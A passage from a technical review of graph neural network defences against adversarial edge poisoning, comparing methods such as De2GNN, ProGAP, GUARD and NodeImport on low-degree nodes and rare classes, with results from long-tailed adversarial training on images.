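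Fang and colleagues tested De2GNN on graphs that Metattack had poisoned with 25% noisy edges. The table gives accuracy on low-degree nodes only. The last four rows are versions of De2GNN, each with one part removed.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 44.0% | 47.8% | 57.9% |
| SVD-GCN | 64.1% | 60.2% | 84.0% |
| Jaccard pruning | 71.4% | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| De2GNN | 74.9% | 70.8% | 84.9% |
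| No pruning | 62.7% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| No added links | 71.8% | 69.2% | 82.7% |
| No similarity graph | 74.8% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| No learned weighting | 69.7% | 68.4% | 82.4% |

On Cora, De2GNN improves on the plain GCN by 31 points, but Jaccard pruning alone, which treats all nodes alike, gains 27. De2GNN's added links are the part aimed at low-degree nodes. Without them, De2GNN does about as well as Jaccard pruning on all three graphs, so the links seem to supply nearly all of its advantage over pruning. They add 3.1 points on Cora, 1.6 on Citeseer and 2.2 on PubMed.

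This comparison also suggests that tuning alone does not explain De2GNN's advantage. Fang and colleagues tuned De2GNN's thresholds but ran the other defences with their default settings, which could have favoured De2GNN. But the version without added links presumably used the tuned thresholds too, and it only matched Jaccard pruning.

The similarity graph adds only 0.1 to 1.1 points. When Fang and colleagues replaced the learned weighting with a small network that took both results as input, accuracy was lower than with no similarity graph.

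It is harder to tell from the results whether De2GNN helps low-degree nodes in particular. On Cora, accuracy on all nodes was higher than on low-degree nodes by only 1.7 points for the plain GCN, 1.0 for Jaccard pruning and 0.5 for De2GNN. These gaps are small partly because most nodes are low-degree. If four-fifths of them are, the gaps between low-degree and high-degree nodes are five times as large, or about 9, 5 and 2 points. De2GNN's gain over Jaccard pruning would then be 3.6 points for low-degree nodes and about 1 point for the rest, so the benefit does appear to go mainly to low-degree nodes. De2GNN was the most accurate model tested at each degree from 1 to 5, except at degree 5 on PubMed.

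On PubMed the gap reverses for the plain GCN, which classified 57.9% of low-degree nodes correctly and 56.5% of all nodes. Metattack mainly damages the learned weights, so the test is a better measure of recovery from badly poisoned training than of protection for an individually targeted low-degree node.

Fang and colleagues did not test De2GNN against an adaptive attack. Most of its protection comes from pruning, which attackers can evade by choosing false neighbours similar to the target node, so it is probably vulnerable to such an attack. The results for the version without pruning give a rough idea of how much protection would remain.

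### Learned prompts for vulnerable nodes

In graph learning, a prompt is a learned vector added to a node's features to steer a pretrained model without changing its weights. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ProGAP, a method that uses prompts to help an edge detector find false edges around vulnerable nodes.

The detector learns on one graph, such as PubMed or a network of Amazon products, to which the researchers have added false edges themselves. It scores each edge by combining the similarity of the features at its two ends with a GCN's assessment of the surroundings. To reuse the detector on a new graph, ProGAP first flags nodes that look unlike their neighbours and nodes with few edges. The cut-off for "few" is

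$$\tau = \text{mean degree} - H \times \text{standard deviation of degree}$$

where $H$ is the average feature similarity across the graph's edges. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5 and $H = 0.2$, the cut-off is 3, so ProGAP flags nodes with one or two edges. With $H = 0.8$, the cut-off would be zero and no node would count as low-degree.

Under the paper's formula, the prompts then go to nodes whose edges lead mostly to flagged nodes. A node whose only link is to a hub would therefore be flagged but get no low-degree prompt.

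All low-degree nodes share one vector, and all low-similarity nodes share another. A shared vector can still help because it changes how strictly the detector treats edges within the group. For example, two nodes with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) to both lowers their similarity to −1, while two identical nodes would keep a similarity of 1. Adding (1, 1) instead raises the first pair's similarity to 0.8. Training can therefore make the check stricter or more lenient for vulnerable nodes, but ProGAP is still a filter and gives them no new neighbours.

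It performed well in the tests. With 25% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, a version pretrained on PubMed reached 77.4%, compared with 73.7% for the best rival defence. On Cora-ML with 50% changed, it reached 77.3%, compared with 72.8% for the best rival and 41.9% for Jaccard pruning. Xue and colleagues count 22 wins in 28 "adversarial settings", but four of the 28 are clean graphs. Two of the results for the version pretrained on the Amazon Computers graph are repeated exactly under a different target graph, so some of that version's figures may be copying errors.

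The low-degree prompt contributed only part of this. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 4.9 points across eight tests, or 1.7 on average. Removing the low-similarity prompt lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on average, and removing either half of the edge detector lowered it by 11 to 16 points on Cora. As with De2GNN, most of the protection comes from a general check on edges.

Xue and colleagues also ran what they call adaptive attacks. After an evasion attack on Cora, ProGAP classified 71.5% of nodes correctly, and the next best defence 63.2%. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that ProGAP is robust even to attackers who know everything about it, because they describe the attacks as "targeting classical defenses", and there is no reason to expect an attack built to defeat GNNGuard to find ProGAP's weak points. The PubMed test is weaker still, because the attack reduced even a plain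 GCN's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.4%.

*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses closely related prompts. It gives one vector to low-degree nodes, another to nodes unlike their neighbours, and a third to nodes at either end of an edge that a detector flags as suspicious. Its models learned from five or ten labels per class. Removing the low-degree prompt changed accuracy by between −3.15 and +2.19 points across eight tests, and the model did better without it in two of them. These results only weakly support treating low degree as a separate signal.

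A second method in the same paper ignores node degree. It trains a simple model on features alone, then uses that model's most confident predictions as extra labels. When both methods started from the same type of pretrained model, the second did better on all eight graphs altered by adaptive attacks. Song and colleagues took these graphs from attacks on four older defences, so this test also used attacks that weren't designed against the methods being tested.

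In *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026) object that GPromptShield finds noise with hand-written rules, which stealthy changes can escape. They instead train their prompts against simulated attacks on edges and features. The objection matters if, for example, the low-degree prompt goes to nodes with fewer than three edges, because one false edge would then remove a degree-2 target from the group that the prompt is meant to protect.

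Neither Xue and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report accuracy by degree, so their tests do not show whether the nodes that receive the low-degree prompt are the ones that benefit.

### Prompts from a node's own features

In *Attribute-guided Dynamic Prompt Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, Liang, Bai and Yang give every node its own prompt instead of one shared by a group. Their method, AttrPrompt, links each node to 10 to 60 others with similar features and runs a GNN on this similarity graph to produce a vector for each node that stands in for missing neighbourhood information. It then rescales the vector according to the node's current neighbours and adds it to the node's features. The original GNN classifies the result with its weights unchanged.

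During training, the method makes the small changes to the graph's connections that most disturb the GNN's predictions. It learns prompts that restore the predictions the GNN made on the clean graph. A further penalty reduces how much the prompts repeat information already in the changed graph.

The tests used random changes to the edges after training. The table compares a GCN with and without the prompts.

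| Random change | Cora, GCN | Cora, AttrPrompt | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, AttrPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of edges deleted | 80.0% | 81.5% | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 50% of edges deleted | 77.0% | 78.9% | 67.8% | 71.8% |
| 50% more edges added | 76.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| 75% more edges added | 72.6% | 74.4% | 64.7% | 65.8% |

Deleting half the edges imitates low degree fairly well, since it cuts Cora's average from about four edges to two. The gains there are modest but consistent, and support the idea that features can partly replace missing neighbours. False edges are harder to deal with because, as Liang and colleagues note, features can make up for lost information more easily than they can correct misleading information. With 75% more edges on Cora, GOOD-AT, which looks for and removes suspicious edges, reached 76.3%, two points more than AttrPrompt.

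Random edges also do much less damage than edges chosen by an attacker. In tests by Fang and colleagues, adding 75% more edges at random lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora less than Metattack did with 25%. Tests with random edges are therefore weak evidence of how AttrPrompt would fare in an attack. Its rescaling step is open to attack in principle, since it uses the current neighbours, including any false ones.

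### Cutting links to the usual false neighbours

*GUARD* focuses on the false neighbours that an attacker connects to a target, rather than on the target itself. Attacks on a GCN tend to use low-degree nodes as false neighbours, and they use the same ones repeatedly. In the paper's attacks on many different targets, 50 nodes accounted for nearly 90% of the false neighbours on Cora and about 80% on PubMed.

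The defence lists the nodes that an attacker is most likely to use and deletes any edge between a listed node and the node it is protecting. It ranks each candidate $v$ by

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\text{strongest class score of } v - \text{its average score for the labelled nodes' classes}}{d_v^{\,\alpha}}$$

A node ranks high if its features point strongly to one class and it has few edges. The theory for a GCN gives $\alpha = 0.5$, but the experiments use $\alpha = 2$, so a degree-1 node scores 16 times as high as a degree-4 node with the same features, instead of twice as high. The list contains 200 nodes on Cora and 500 on PubMed. It needs computing only once and works for any target.

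The next table shows accuracy on 1,000 targets in Cora, each attacked with as many changes as it had edges. The third column is for a simpler version that lists the lowest-degree nodes and ignores their features.

| Attack | GCN alone | Lowest-degree list | GUARD's list | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 13.8% | 38.7% | 81.7% | 59.9% |
| FGA | 11.9% | 34.9% | 75.5% | 54.1% |
| RBCD | 10.7% | 35.2% | 71.3% | 60.4% |
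| IG-FGSM | 15.2% | 29.5% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Nettack | 7.9% | 22.6% | 56.4% | 57.8% |

Without an attack, a GCN was 82.7% accurate with or without the defence. That makes sense, because an ordinary node in a sparse graph rarely links to any of the 200 listed nodes.

Low degree alone is a poor predictor of which nodes attackers will use. On PubMed, about 12,400 nodes (63%) have one or two edges, so a list of the 500 lowest-degree nodes covers only 4% of them. That list gave no protection against SGA, with accuracy at 4.0% whether or not it was used. GUARD's own list raised accuracy to 77.6% because it also takes account of how misleading each node's features would be.

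The paper doesn't test an attack that avoids the list. An attacker who trains a similar stand-in model could estimate which nodes are on it and choose from the other 2,285 nodes in Cora. These are weaker false neighbours by GUARD's own measure, and the researchers consider the influence of any node below the top 200 marginal. But Nettack, which was not designed to avoid the list, still brought accuracy down to 56.4%, so an attack can succeed with weaker neighbours.

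GUARD protects nodes against low-degree neighbours, which is different from protecting low-degree nodes. The paper does not break down its results by target degree. A degree-1 target should gain as much as any other when the false neighbour is on the list, but it has less to rely on when the false neighbour is not.

### Methods built for clean graphs

Other methods aim to raise accuracy on low-degree nodes when there is no attack. LTE4G trains specialist models for groups of nodes. Tail-GNN learns from high-degree nodes what a full neighbourhood looks like, then fills in what low-degree nodes lack. Cold Brew finds existing nodes to serve as extra neighbours.

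In *GraphPatcher*, Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared these two with their own method, which creates artificial neighbours. GraphPatcher starts from a trained GNN and leaves it unchanged. It makes a series of copies of a node's neighbourhood, each with more neighbours deleted at random, then works back from the sparsest. At each step, it attaches one artificial node whose features bring the GNN's prediction close to its prediction for the next, fuller copy. It later adds artificial neighbours in the same way to nodes that really have few. The benefit levels off at about four artificial neighbours.

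Ju and colleagues define low-degree nodes as the third of nodes with the fewest edges and high-degree nodes as the third with the most.

| Method | Cora, low | Cora, high | Citeseer, low | Citeseer, high | WikiCS, low | WikiCS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.3% | 86.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% | 73.0% | 83.4% |
| Tail-GNN | 71.2% | 84.1% | 57.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 78.9% |
| Cold Brew | 73.8% | 84.8% | 65.6% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
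| GraphPatcher | 78.1% | 88.0% | 67.3% | 76.7% | 74.0% | 83.5% |

Tail-GNN raised accuracy on low-degree nodes in four of the eight graphs where it could run and lowered it in the other four. It also lowered accuracy on high-degree nodes in seven of the eight. Ju and colleagues think this is because the method trains mostly on low-degree nodes, some of which are high-degree nodes with neighbours removed. They ran these tests and have a competing method, but they used the settings Tail-GNN's developers recommend.

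GraphPatcher improved low-degree accuracy on all nine graphs in the main comparison while leaving high-degree accuracy roughly unchanged. It also helped GRAND, one of the defences in the previous section, raising its low-degree accuracy on PubMed from 80.5% to 84.7%. Both accuracies were measured on clean data, so they do not show that the combination is robust.

DegFairGNN, introduced in *On Generalized Degree Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Nguyen and Fang, 2023), adds a learned correction to each node's aggregated features, with separate corrections for low-degree and high-degree nodes. In training, it penalises differences between the two groups' average predictions. The penalty assumes that the classes are about equally common in both groups, which may be false for rare classes. If 10% of new, low-degree accounts are fraudulent but only 2% of established, high-degree ones are,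 equal averages would mean missing fraud among the new accounts or raising false alarms among the established ones.

Liu and colleagues compute each correction from the node's neighbourhood. A false neighbour would therefore enter the calculation twice, through ordinary aggregation and through the correction.

### Whether borrowed neighbours survive an attack

How well extra neighbours protect a node depends on when a method chooses them and what information it uses. In the earlier averaging example, a degree-1 node and its true neighbour each score 0.4, and one false neighbour with a score of −1 flips the prediction. The table gives the sum of the node's inputs when a method adds four more neighbours. A negative sum means a wrong prediction.

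| Extra neighbours | Score of each | Sum with one false edge | Sum if the false edge is removed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chosen before the attack | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Chosen for similar features | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Copies of the attacked average | −0.07 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Members of the class predicted after the attack | −1 | −4.2 | −3.2 |

Adding neighbours chosen before the attack raises the number of false edges needed for the attack to succeed from one to three. Adding neighbours that copy the attacked average has no effect, because they only repeat the change the false edge has already made. Adding members of the wrongly predicted class is worse than adding none, because they keep the prediction wrong even after the false edge is removed.

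GraphPatcher runs at test time, so in an evasion attack its input would include the false neighbour along with the true one. It is trained to repair neighbourhoods with missing members but not to detect false ones, so it would probably fall somewhere near the fourth row. Poisoning could affect GraphPatcher's own training, because it learns to reproduce the predictions of the GNN it is used with. If that GNN has learned bad weights, the artificial neighbours will reproduce its mistakes. Fang and colleagues likewise expect methods designed for clean graphs to do poorly on attacked ones, but they did not test any.

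De2GNN's added links belong in the last row whenever its stand-in model is wrong. That model is in effect a GCN with Jaccard pruning, which misclassified about 29% of Cora's low-degree nodes after Metattack. The confidence cut-off should screen out some of these errors. The links still helped overall, as the ablation shows, but adding fewer worked slightly better than adding many. Fang and colleagues suggest that the stand-in model's mistakes explain this.

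Their version without pruning comes closest to testing whether adding links helps when the graph is still poisoned. It classified 62.7% of Cora's low-degree nodes correctly, 19 points more than the plain GCN. But this version also used the similarity graph, which Metattack had not touched and which may account for much of the improvement. A test that added links to the unpruned graph without using the similarity graph would separate the two effects.

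Adding links can also help an attacker. Under De2GNN's rule, a node that ranks among the most confident members of a class gets links to every low-degree node confidently assigned to that class. An attacker who controlled such a node would reach perhaps hundreds of targets without using any of the edge budget on them. The node has to look like a clear example of the class to be chosen, which limits the harm it can do at first, but the attacker could change its features once the links are in place. In a GCN, the node's effect on each target would be weaker because it has so many edges. A model that uses a plain mean would not reduce the effect in this way.

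Similarity graphs are harder to exploit in this way. A fake account could become a target's neighbour by copying its features, without forging a link, but the copy would have the same score as the target and so barely change the average. The attacker would need features similar enough to the target's to be chosen as a neighbour, yet different enough to mislead the model. Changing the target's own features is a more promising attack, because it alters the node's input and can also replace all of its neighbours at once.

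Similar features can also mislead a model when there is no attack. Paper A, from the example at the start, has a theory paper's vocabulary (0.4) but cites two neural-networks papers, which bring its average to 0.7. Adding ten papers with vocabulary like A's to the same average would lower it to 0.47, and the model would classify A as a theory paper. De2GNN reduces this risk by keeping the two graphs separate and learning how much weight to give each one.

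Predicted classmates are especially doubtful for nodes that are both low-degree and rare-class, although this is an inference from separate experiments. Guo and colleagues found that a GCN trained on very few rare-class labels misses most of Cora's rare-class papers. A stand-in model trained on such labels would assign most low-degree papers from those classes to the wrong class. Where it did so confidently, De2GNN would link the papers to the most typical members of the wrong class. The similarity graph does not use labels, so it might help these papers more than it helped the average low-degree node in the tests.

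## Rebalancing and adversarial training for rare classes

Rebalancing is meant to correct a model's bias against rare classes. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, is meant to make its predictions harder for an attacker to change. Most tests of rebalancing on graphs have not included an attacker. On images, researchers have combined the two methods and measured the results separately for rare and frequent classes.

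### Moving the boundary back

The simplest form of rebalancing is a reweighted loss. If one class has 100 labelled nodes and another has ten, each label in the smaller class counts ten times as much. A margin loss instead requires rare-class nodes to beat the other classes by more. One common version, balanced softmax, uses

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\frac{n_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{z_c}}$$

where $z_c$ is the node's score for class $c$, $n_c$ is the number of labelled nodes in that class, and $y$ is the true class. With a skew of 10 to 1, a rare-class node must score ln 10, or about 2.3, higher against the common class than it would if the classes were equal. The model then classifies new nodes without the $n_c$ terms.

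In the earlier two-class example, the same ln 10 pushed the decision boundary towards the rare class, so balanced softmax should move it back to the midpoint. A typical rare node with one neighbour would then flip after three false edges instead of one, and a typical common node after three instead of four. With noisy scores, one false edge would flip about 17% of correctly classified nodes in either class, compared with 37% of the rare nodes and 5% of the common ones without rebalancing. Rebalancing should therefore make rare nodes harder to flip and common ones somewhat easier. No graph study appears to have tested this with an attack.

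### Choosing which nodes to learn from

A reweighted loss gives the same weight to every node in a class, including mislabelled or atypical ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Node Importance Assessment*, judge each node separately. Their method, NodeImport, sets aside a small reference set with equal numbers of nodes from each class. It trains on a node only if doing so should improve the model's predictions for the reference set.

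Training on each node in turn to measure its effect would be far too slow, so NodeImport estimates the effect from how similar the node's features and neighbourhood are to those of a reference node, and from whether the model makes errors in the same direction on both.

NodeImport adds up the effects that training on a node should have on a set of reference nodes, and keeps the node if the total is positive. Suppose the model gives a rare-class reference node a 30% chance of being in the rare class, and a rare-class training node a 40% chance. Both probabilities are too low, so training on the second node should help with the first. A common-class node with a 90% chance of being common has the opposite error, because its rare-class probability is still too high. If its neighbourhood resembles the reference node's, training on it should also lower the reference node's rare-class probability,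 which counts against keeping it.

It applies the same test to unlabelled nodes, using the model's own predictions as labels, and to synthetic nodes, which it makes by mixing the features, neighbours and labels of two real nodes. The table gives a GCN's balanced accuracy when the largest class had 50 times as many training labels as the smallest. GraphENS is an earlier method that creates synthetic nodes, and Computers is a graph of products that Amazon customers bought together.

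| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.4% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted loss | 81.7% | 61.0% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| Balanced softmax | 81.9% | 64.9% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| GraphENS | 82.2% | 63.1% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| NodeImport | 83.7% | 65.1% | 84.0% | 90.8% |

NodeImport is the most accurate method on all four graphs, but simple reweighting achieves most of the gain. On PubMed, reweighting gains 29 points and NodeImport gains 32.

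In all three of Chen and colleagues' ablation tests, adding only the selected unlabelled nodes raised balanced accuracy more than adding only the selected synthetic ones, although the researchers credit the synthetic nodes with the largest improvement in general. On Citeseer with GraphSAGE, the unlabelled nodes raised balanced accuracy from 48.2% to 60.0%, while the synthetic nodes raised it to 56.4%. This matters for security because the unlabelled nodes get their labels from the model's predictions, which false edges can change.

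### Adding links to the rare class

*GraphSB* changes the graph before it creates synthetic nodes. Its first version, from 2025, linked rare-class nodes to similar nodes nearby, and set the number of links by the average degree of the common classes. The 2026 version is more selective. It looks for nodes that meet three conditions:

- A model that sees only features puts the node in a common class.
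- That model's second choice is a rare class, with a probability above 25%.
- The predictions for the node's neighbours favour the rare classes.

GraphSB links each such node to an anchor, the most similar labelled node in the second-choice class. It adds the link only if the node is more similar to the anchor than the anchor's existing neighbours are on average. It then spreads information over ten small steps, so the new links also affect nodes further away.

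Adding this procedure to four existing methods that create synthetic nodes raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on Cora, 6.6 on Citeseer and 3.2 on Computers. In the ablation, the new links themselves brought only marginal gains on Cora and WikiCS. They helped much more on Cora-Full, which has a severe natural skew.

These links could protect a node if GraphSB adds them before an attack, as with the links added for low-degree nodes. After poisoning, the third condition can exclude the nodes that need help. Suppose there are two classes and a rare node qualifies with one neighbour, which the model gives a 60% chance of being rare. If an attacker adds a neighbour with a 10% chance, the average falls to 35% and the node no longer qualifies.

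An attacker could also use the rule to draw common nodes into the rare class. Linking a borderline common node to a few rare ones would create the disagreement between features and neighbours that leads GraphSB to add another link to the rare class.

### Robust to imbalance, not to an attacker

*GraphSB* tests robustness to the training imbalance ratio, not to adversarial attack. On Cora, the researchers gave each common class 20 labels and cut the number for each rare class from 18 to 2. GraphSB's AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks members of a class above other nodes, fell only from 0.967 to 0.945, compared with a fall from 0.925 to 0.843 without rebalancing. Chen and colleagues similarly found that NodeImport's advantage grew as the imbalance ratio rose from 5:1 to 50:1.

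These tests don't include added false edges, so a model could keep its accuracy at every skew and still change its prediction for most rare nodes after one false edge. GraphSB deletes 10% of edges at random during training, but learning to handle missing edges prepares a model poorly for an attacker who adds misleading ones.

GDeR (2024) addresses imbalance and robustness together by repeatedly selecting a balanced, representative subset of the training graphs to train on. However, it covers tasks in which a model makes a prediction for a whole graph, such as a molecule, and its robustness tests use noisy training data. The method does not transfer directly to node classification because deleting a node from a citation graph, unlike leaving out a molecule, changes the neighbourhood of every paper linked to it.

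### Learning from attacked images

Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change to each training example that most increases the model's loss, then updates the model to classify the changed examples correctly. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of this method with rare classes. Its experiments used CIFAR-10-LT, a version of a ten-class image dataset in which the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

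With ordinary training, the model classified 77.2% of clean test images correctly, but none after a standard attack called PGD. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 62.3%, with the largest losses in the rare classes, but the model still classified 28.2% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

Wu and colleagues then added existing rebalancing methods. A class-frequency correction like balanced softmax raised clean accuracy by 12 points, to 74.5%, but AutoAttack accuracy by only 2.4 points, to 30.6%. The attack flipped about 59% of the images that the rebalanced model had classified correctly, compared with 55% without rebalancing. Many of the images that rebalancing had corrected were probably close to the decision boundary, where the attack could easily make the model misclassify them again.

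Some methods only appeared to improve robustness. Rescaling the classifier by class size raised accuracy under PGD from 29.3% to 39.1%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 28.2%. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and changing the scale of the scores makes that gradient less useful without making the model more robust. A rebalanced GNN could look robust to gradient-based graph attacks for the same reason.

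Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, combines class-dependent margins with a classifier that ignores the length of an image's representation, because successful attacks tended to increase that length. Its accuracy was 74.5% on clean images and 32.0% under AutoAttack.

### Frequent and rare classes under attack

*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same dataset under PGD. It reported averages for all ten classes and for the eight rarest, so the averages for the two most frequent classes can be calculated.

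| Method | Frequent, clean | Frequent, attacked | Rare, clean | Rare, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 96.6% | 78.6% | 46.3% | 13.2% |
| RoBal | 89.6% | 60.5% | 68.1% | 26.7% |
| TAET | 88.1% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 26.1% |
| CGRm | 86.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 27.9% |

With adversarial training alone, the attack flipped about 19% of correctly classified images in the frequent classes and 71% in the rare ones. The rare classes were both harder to classify and easier to attack. Graph research lacks this comparison. Some of the gap comes from the images themselves, since Wu and colleagues found that three of the eight rarer classes were unusually vulnerable even when every class had the same number of training images.

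But class size also matters. In the same study, frequent classes were more robust after training on skewed data than after training on the full, balanced dataset. The model's bias towards those classes made them harder to attack, as the boundary-shift argument predicts. In Zhao and colleagues' table, every form of rebalancing removes some of that protection and roughly doubles the rare classes' accuracy under attack.

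CGRm, Zhao and colleagues' method, also adjusts training according to which classes images are mistaken for. Every ten epochs it attacks part of the training data and records the wrong class assigned to each misclassified image. For each true class, it then requires a wider margin against up to three wrong classes. Wrong classes get more weight if they receive many errors, have many training images and lie close to the true class in the model's representation. If two wrong classes are equally close and each receive 20% of the errors, but one has 25 times as many images, the larger one gets five times the weight.

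In an ablation with a different form of adversarial training, removing this targeted margin lowered accuracy under attack on rare classes from 27.1% to 24.6% but slightly raised the average over all classes. With a larger network and a stronger attack, AutoAttack, CGRm was only slightly more accurate than RoBal on the rare classes (25.1% versus 24.5%). On a 100-class dataset, RoBal was slightly ahead.

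*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adjusts to each class's loss instead of its size, because a class can have many images and still be weak. It trains on clean images for 40 epochs before starting adversarial training. On a milder skew of 10 to 1, its accuracy under PGD on the five rarest classes ranged from 24% for dogs to 36% for ships, compared with 10% to 19% for adversarial training alone. Some of this gain may again depend on the attack, since TAET's lead over an earlier balanced-softmax method, averaged over all classes, was 8.3 points under PGD but 5.3 under AutoAttack.

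Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on skin-lesion images, where the most common of seven diagnoses appears 59 times as often as the rarest. Results for the two rarest diagnoses varied widely with every method, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra weight TAET gives such classes may not be enough. *Posterior Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that adversarial training still breaks down on the worst-performing classes, which are often rare.

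### Stronger training attacks for rare classes

In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the loss unchanged and train against larger attacks on rare classes. They point out that a real attacker can target those classes however seldom they occur. Their method, RobustLT, adds an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\ln K}$ to the attack size, where $K$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the class in question. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the attack size varies between classes. With the class imbalance of CIFAR-10-LT and $\alpha = 0.3$, training attacks would be 0.7 times the usual size for the largest class and about 1.6 times for the smallest.

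In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding RobustLT to adversarial training raised attacked accuracy on the rare classes from 13.2% to 18.6%. Their clean accuracy barely changed, so the share of correct rare-class predictions that the attack flipped fell from 71% to about 60%. Attacked accuracy on the frequent classes stayed at about 80%. The gain is smaller than that from rebalancing, but it shows that a rare class can become more robust to attack even when its clean accuracy hardly changes.

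### What carries over to graphs

Correcting for class frequency should carry over best to graph models, because it acts on the model's scores, not its inputs. A graph model could also record which classes it assigns attacked rare nodes to, as CGRm does. These are likely to be the classes that already supply many of the rare nodes' neighbours.

Class-specific attack sizes are harder to transfer to graphs. A pixel can change by 1.6 times the usual amount, but an edge is either present or absent, so the next budget after one false edge is two. Two false edges often change a degree-1 node's correct class, as seen in the block model, so training rare degree-1 nodes to withstand two could make the model over-robust. The graph version of adversarial training by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues avoids much of this problem by tying each node's budget to its degree, but it does not vary the budget by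 class.

Separate budgets would also interfere with one another. A false edge affects both nodes it connects and, in a two-layer model, their neighbours too, whereas changing one training image leaves the others unchanged. Since rare nodes often have common-class neighbours, a strong training attack on the rare class would also change the inputs of many common-class nodes.

Graphs have one advantage over images, which is that many graph tests hide the labels of rare-class nodes but keep the nodes, whereas CIFAR-10-LT discards most of the rare-class images. Methods such as NodeImport can learn from those unlabelled nodes, provided that an attacker hasn't corrupted the predictions used to label them.

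### More detections, more false alarms

The image test sets contain equal numbers from each class, so they understate how much enlarging the rare class's region lowers precision. Suppose the two-class example has 1,000 common nodes and 100 rare ones, each with one neighbour. With the original boundary, the model finds 73 of the rare nodes and wrongly flags 13 common ones. Moving the boundary to the midpoint lets it find 92 rare nodes, but it wrongly flags 79 common ones, so precision falls from 85% to 54% before any attack.

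Balanced softmax seems to have added false alarms on the Computers graph, whose test set is highly skewed. It raised the GCN's balanced accuracy by 19 points, but its macro F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, by only 14. On Cora, the benefit clearly outweighed any extra false alarms. With GraphSAGE, the F1 score of the rarest class rose from 53.6% to 68.4% with balanced softmax and to 74.1% with NodeImport.

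An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately, since moving the boundary makes common nodes easier to push into the rare class. With a fraud detector, a malicious user could then get a larger number of honest accounts blocked.

The size of the trade-off can be set after training. Wu and colleagues got almost the same clean and AutoAttack accuracy when they applied the class-frequency correction only at prediction time. An operator could therefore train one model and adjust the correction according to how serious missed cases are relative to false alarms.

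### When one of the few labels is wrong

Rebalancing also amplifies any mistake in the rare labels. Suppose a rare class has five labelled nodes, one of them poisoned, and the common class has 20. Reweighting makes each rare label count four times. A method that creates 15 synthetic nodes, each an equal mix of two randomly chosen rare nodes, would use the poisoned node in about six of them. The poisoned node has the same total influence in both cases, but mixing makes that influence harder to find and remove. If the method also copies neighbours, it spreads false edges from a labelled node to the synthetic ones.

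Synthetic nodes can dominate what a model learns about a rare class. In *GraphIFE*, Zeng, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained GCNs on Cora and PubMed with a class imbalance of 100 to 1. Late in training, synthetic nodes contributed most of the rare classes' loss in every method they compared except GraphSMOTE, which mixes nodes of the same class. The synthetic nodes' representations also differed from those of real rare nodes, by an amount that varied with the method. The labels were clean, so the result shows how much influence a poisoned label could gain through the synthetic nodes made from it, but doesn't measure the harm it would do.

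An attacker can weaken GraphSB's similarity check because the threshold depends on the anchor's current neighbours. If an anchor's only neighbour has a similarity of 0.8, a new link must exceed 0.8. Adding a false neighbour with a similarity of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.5, and GraphSB may then attach less suitable nodes to the anchor.

NodeImport could screen out synthetic nodes that carry a poisoned label, but only if its reference set is clean. It picks reference nodes that are close to the other labelled nodes in their class, which should exclude an isolated bad label when the class has many good ones. If a class has only two labelled nodes, both are equally central, so this criterion cannot exclude the poisoned one. If that node enters the reference set, NodeImport will favour training nodes that reinforce the mistake.
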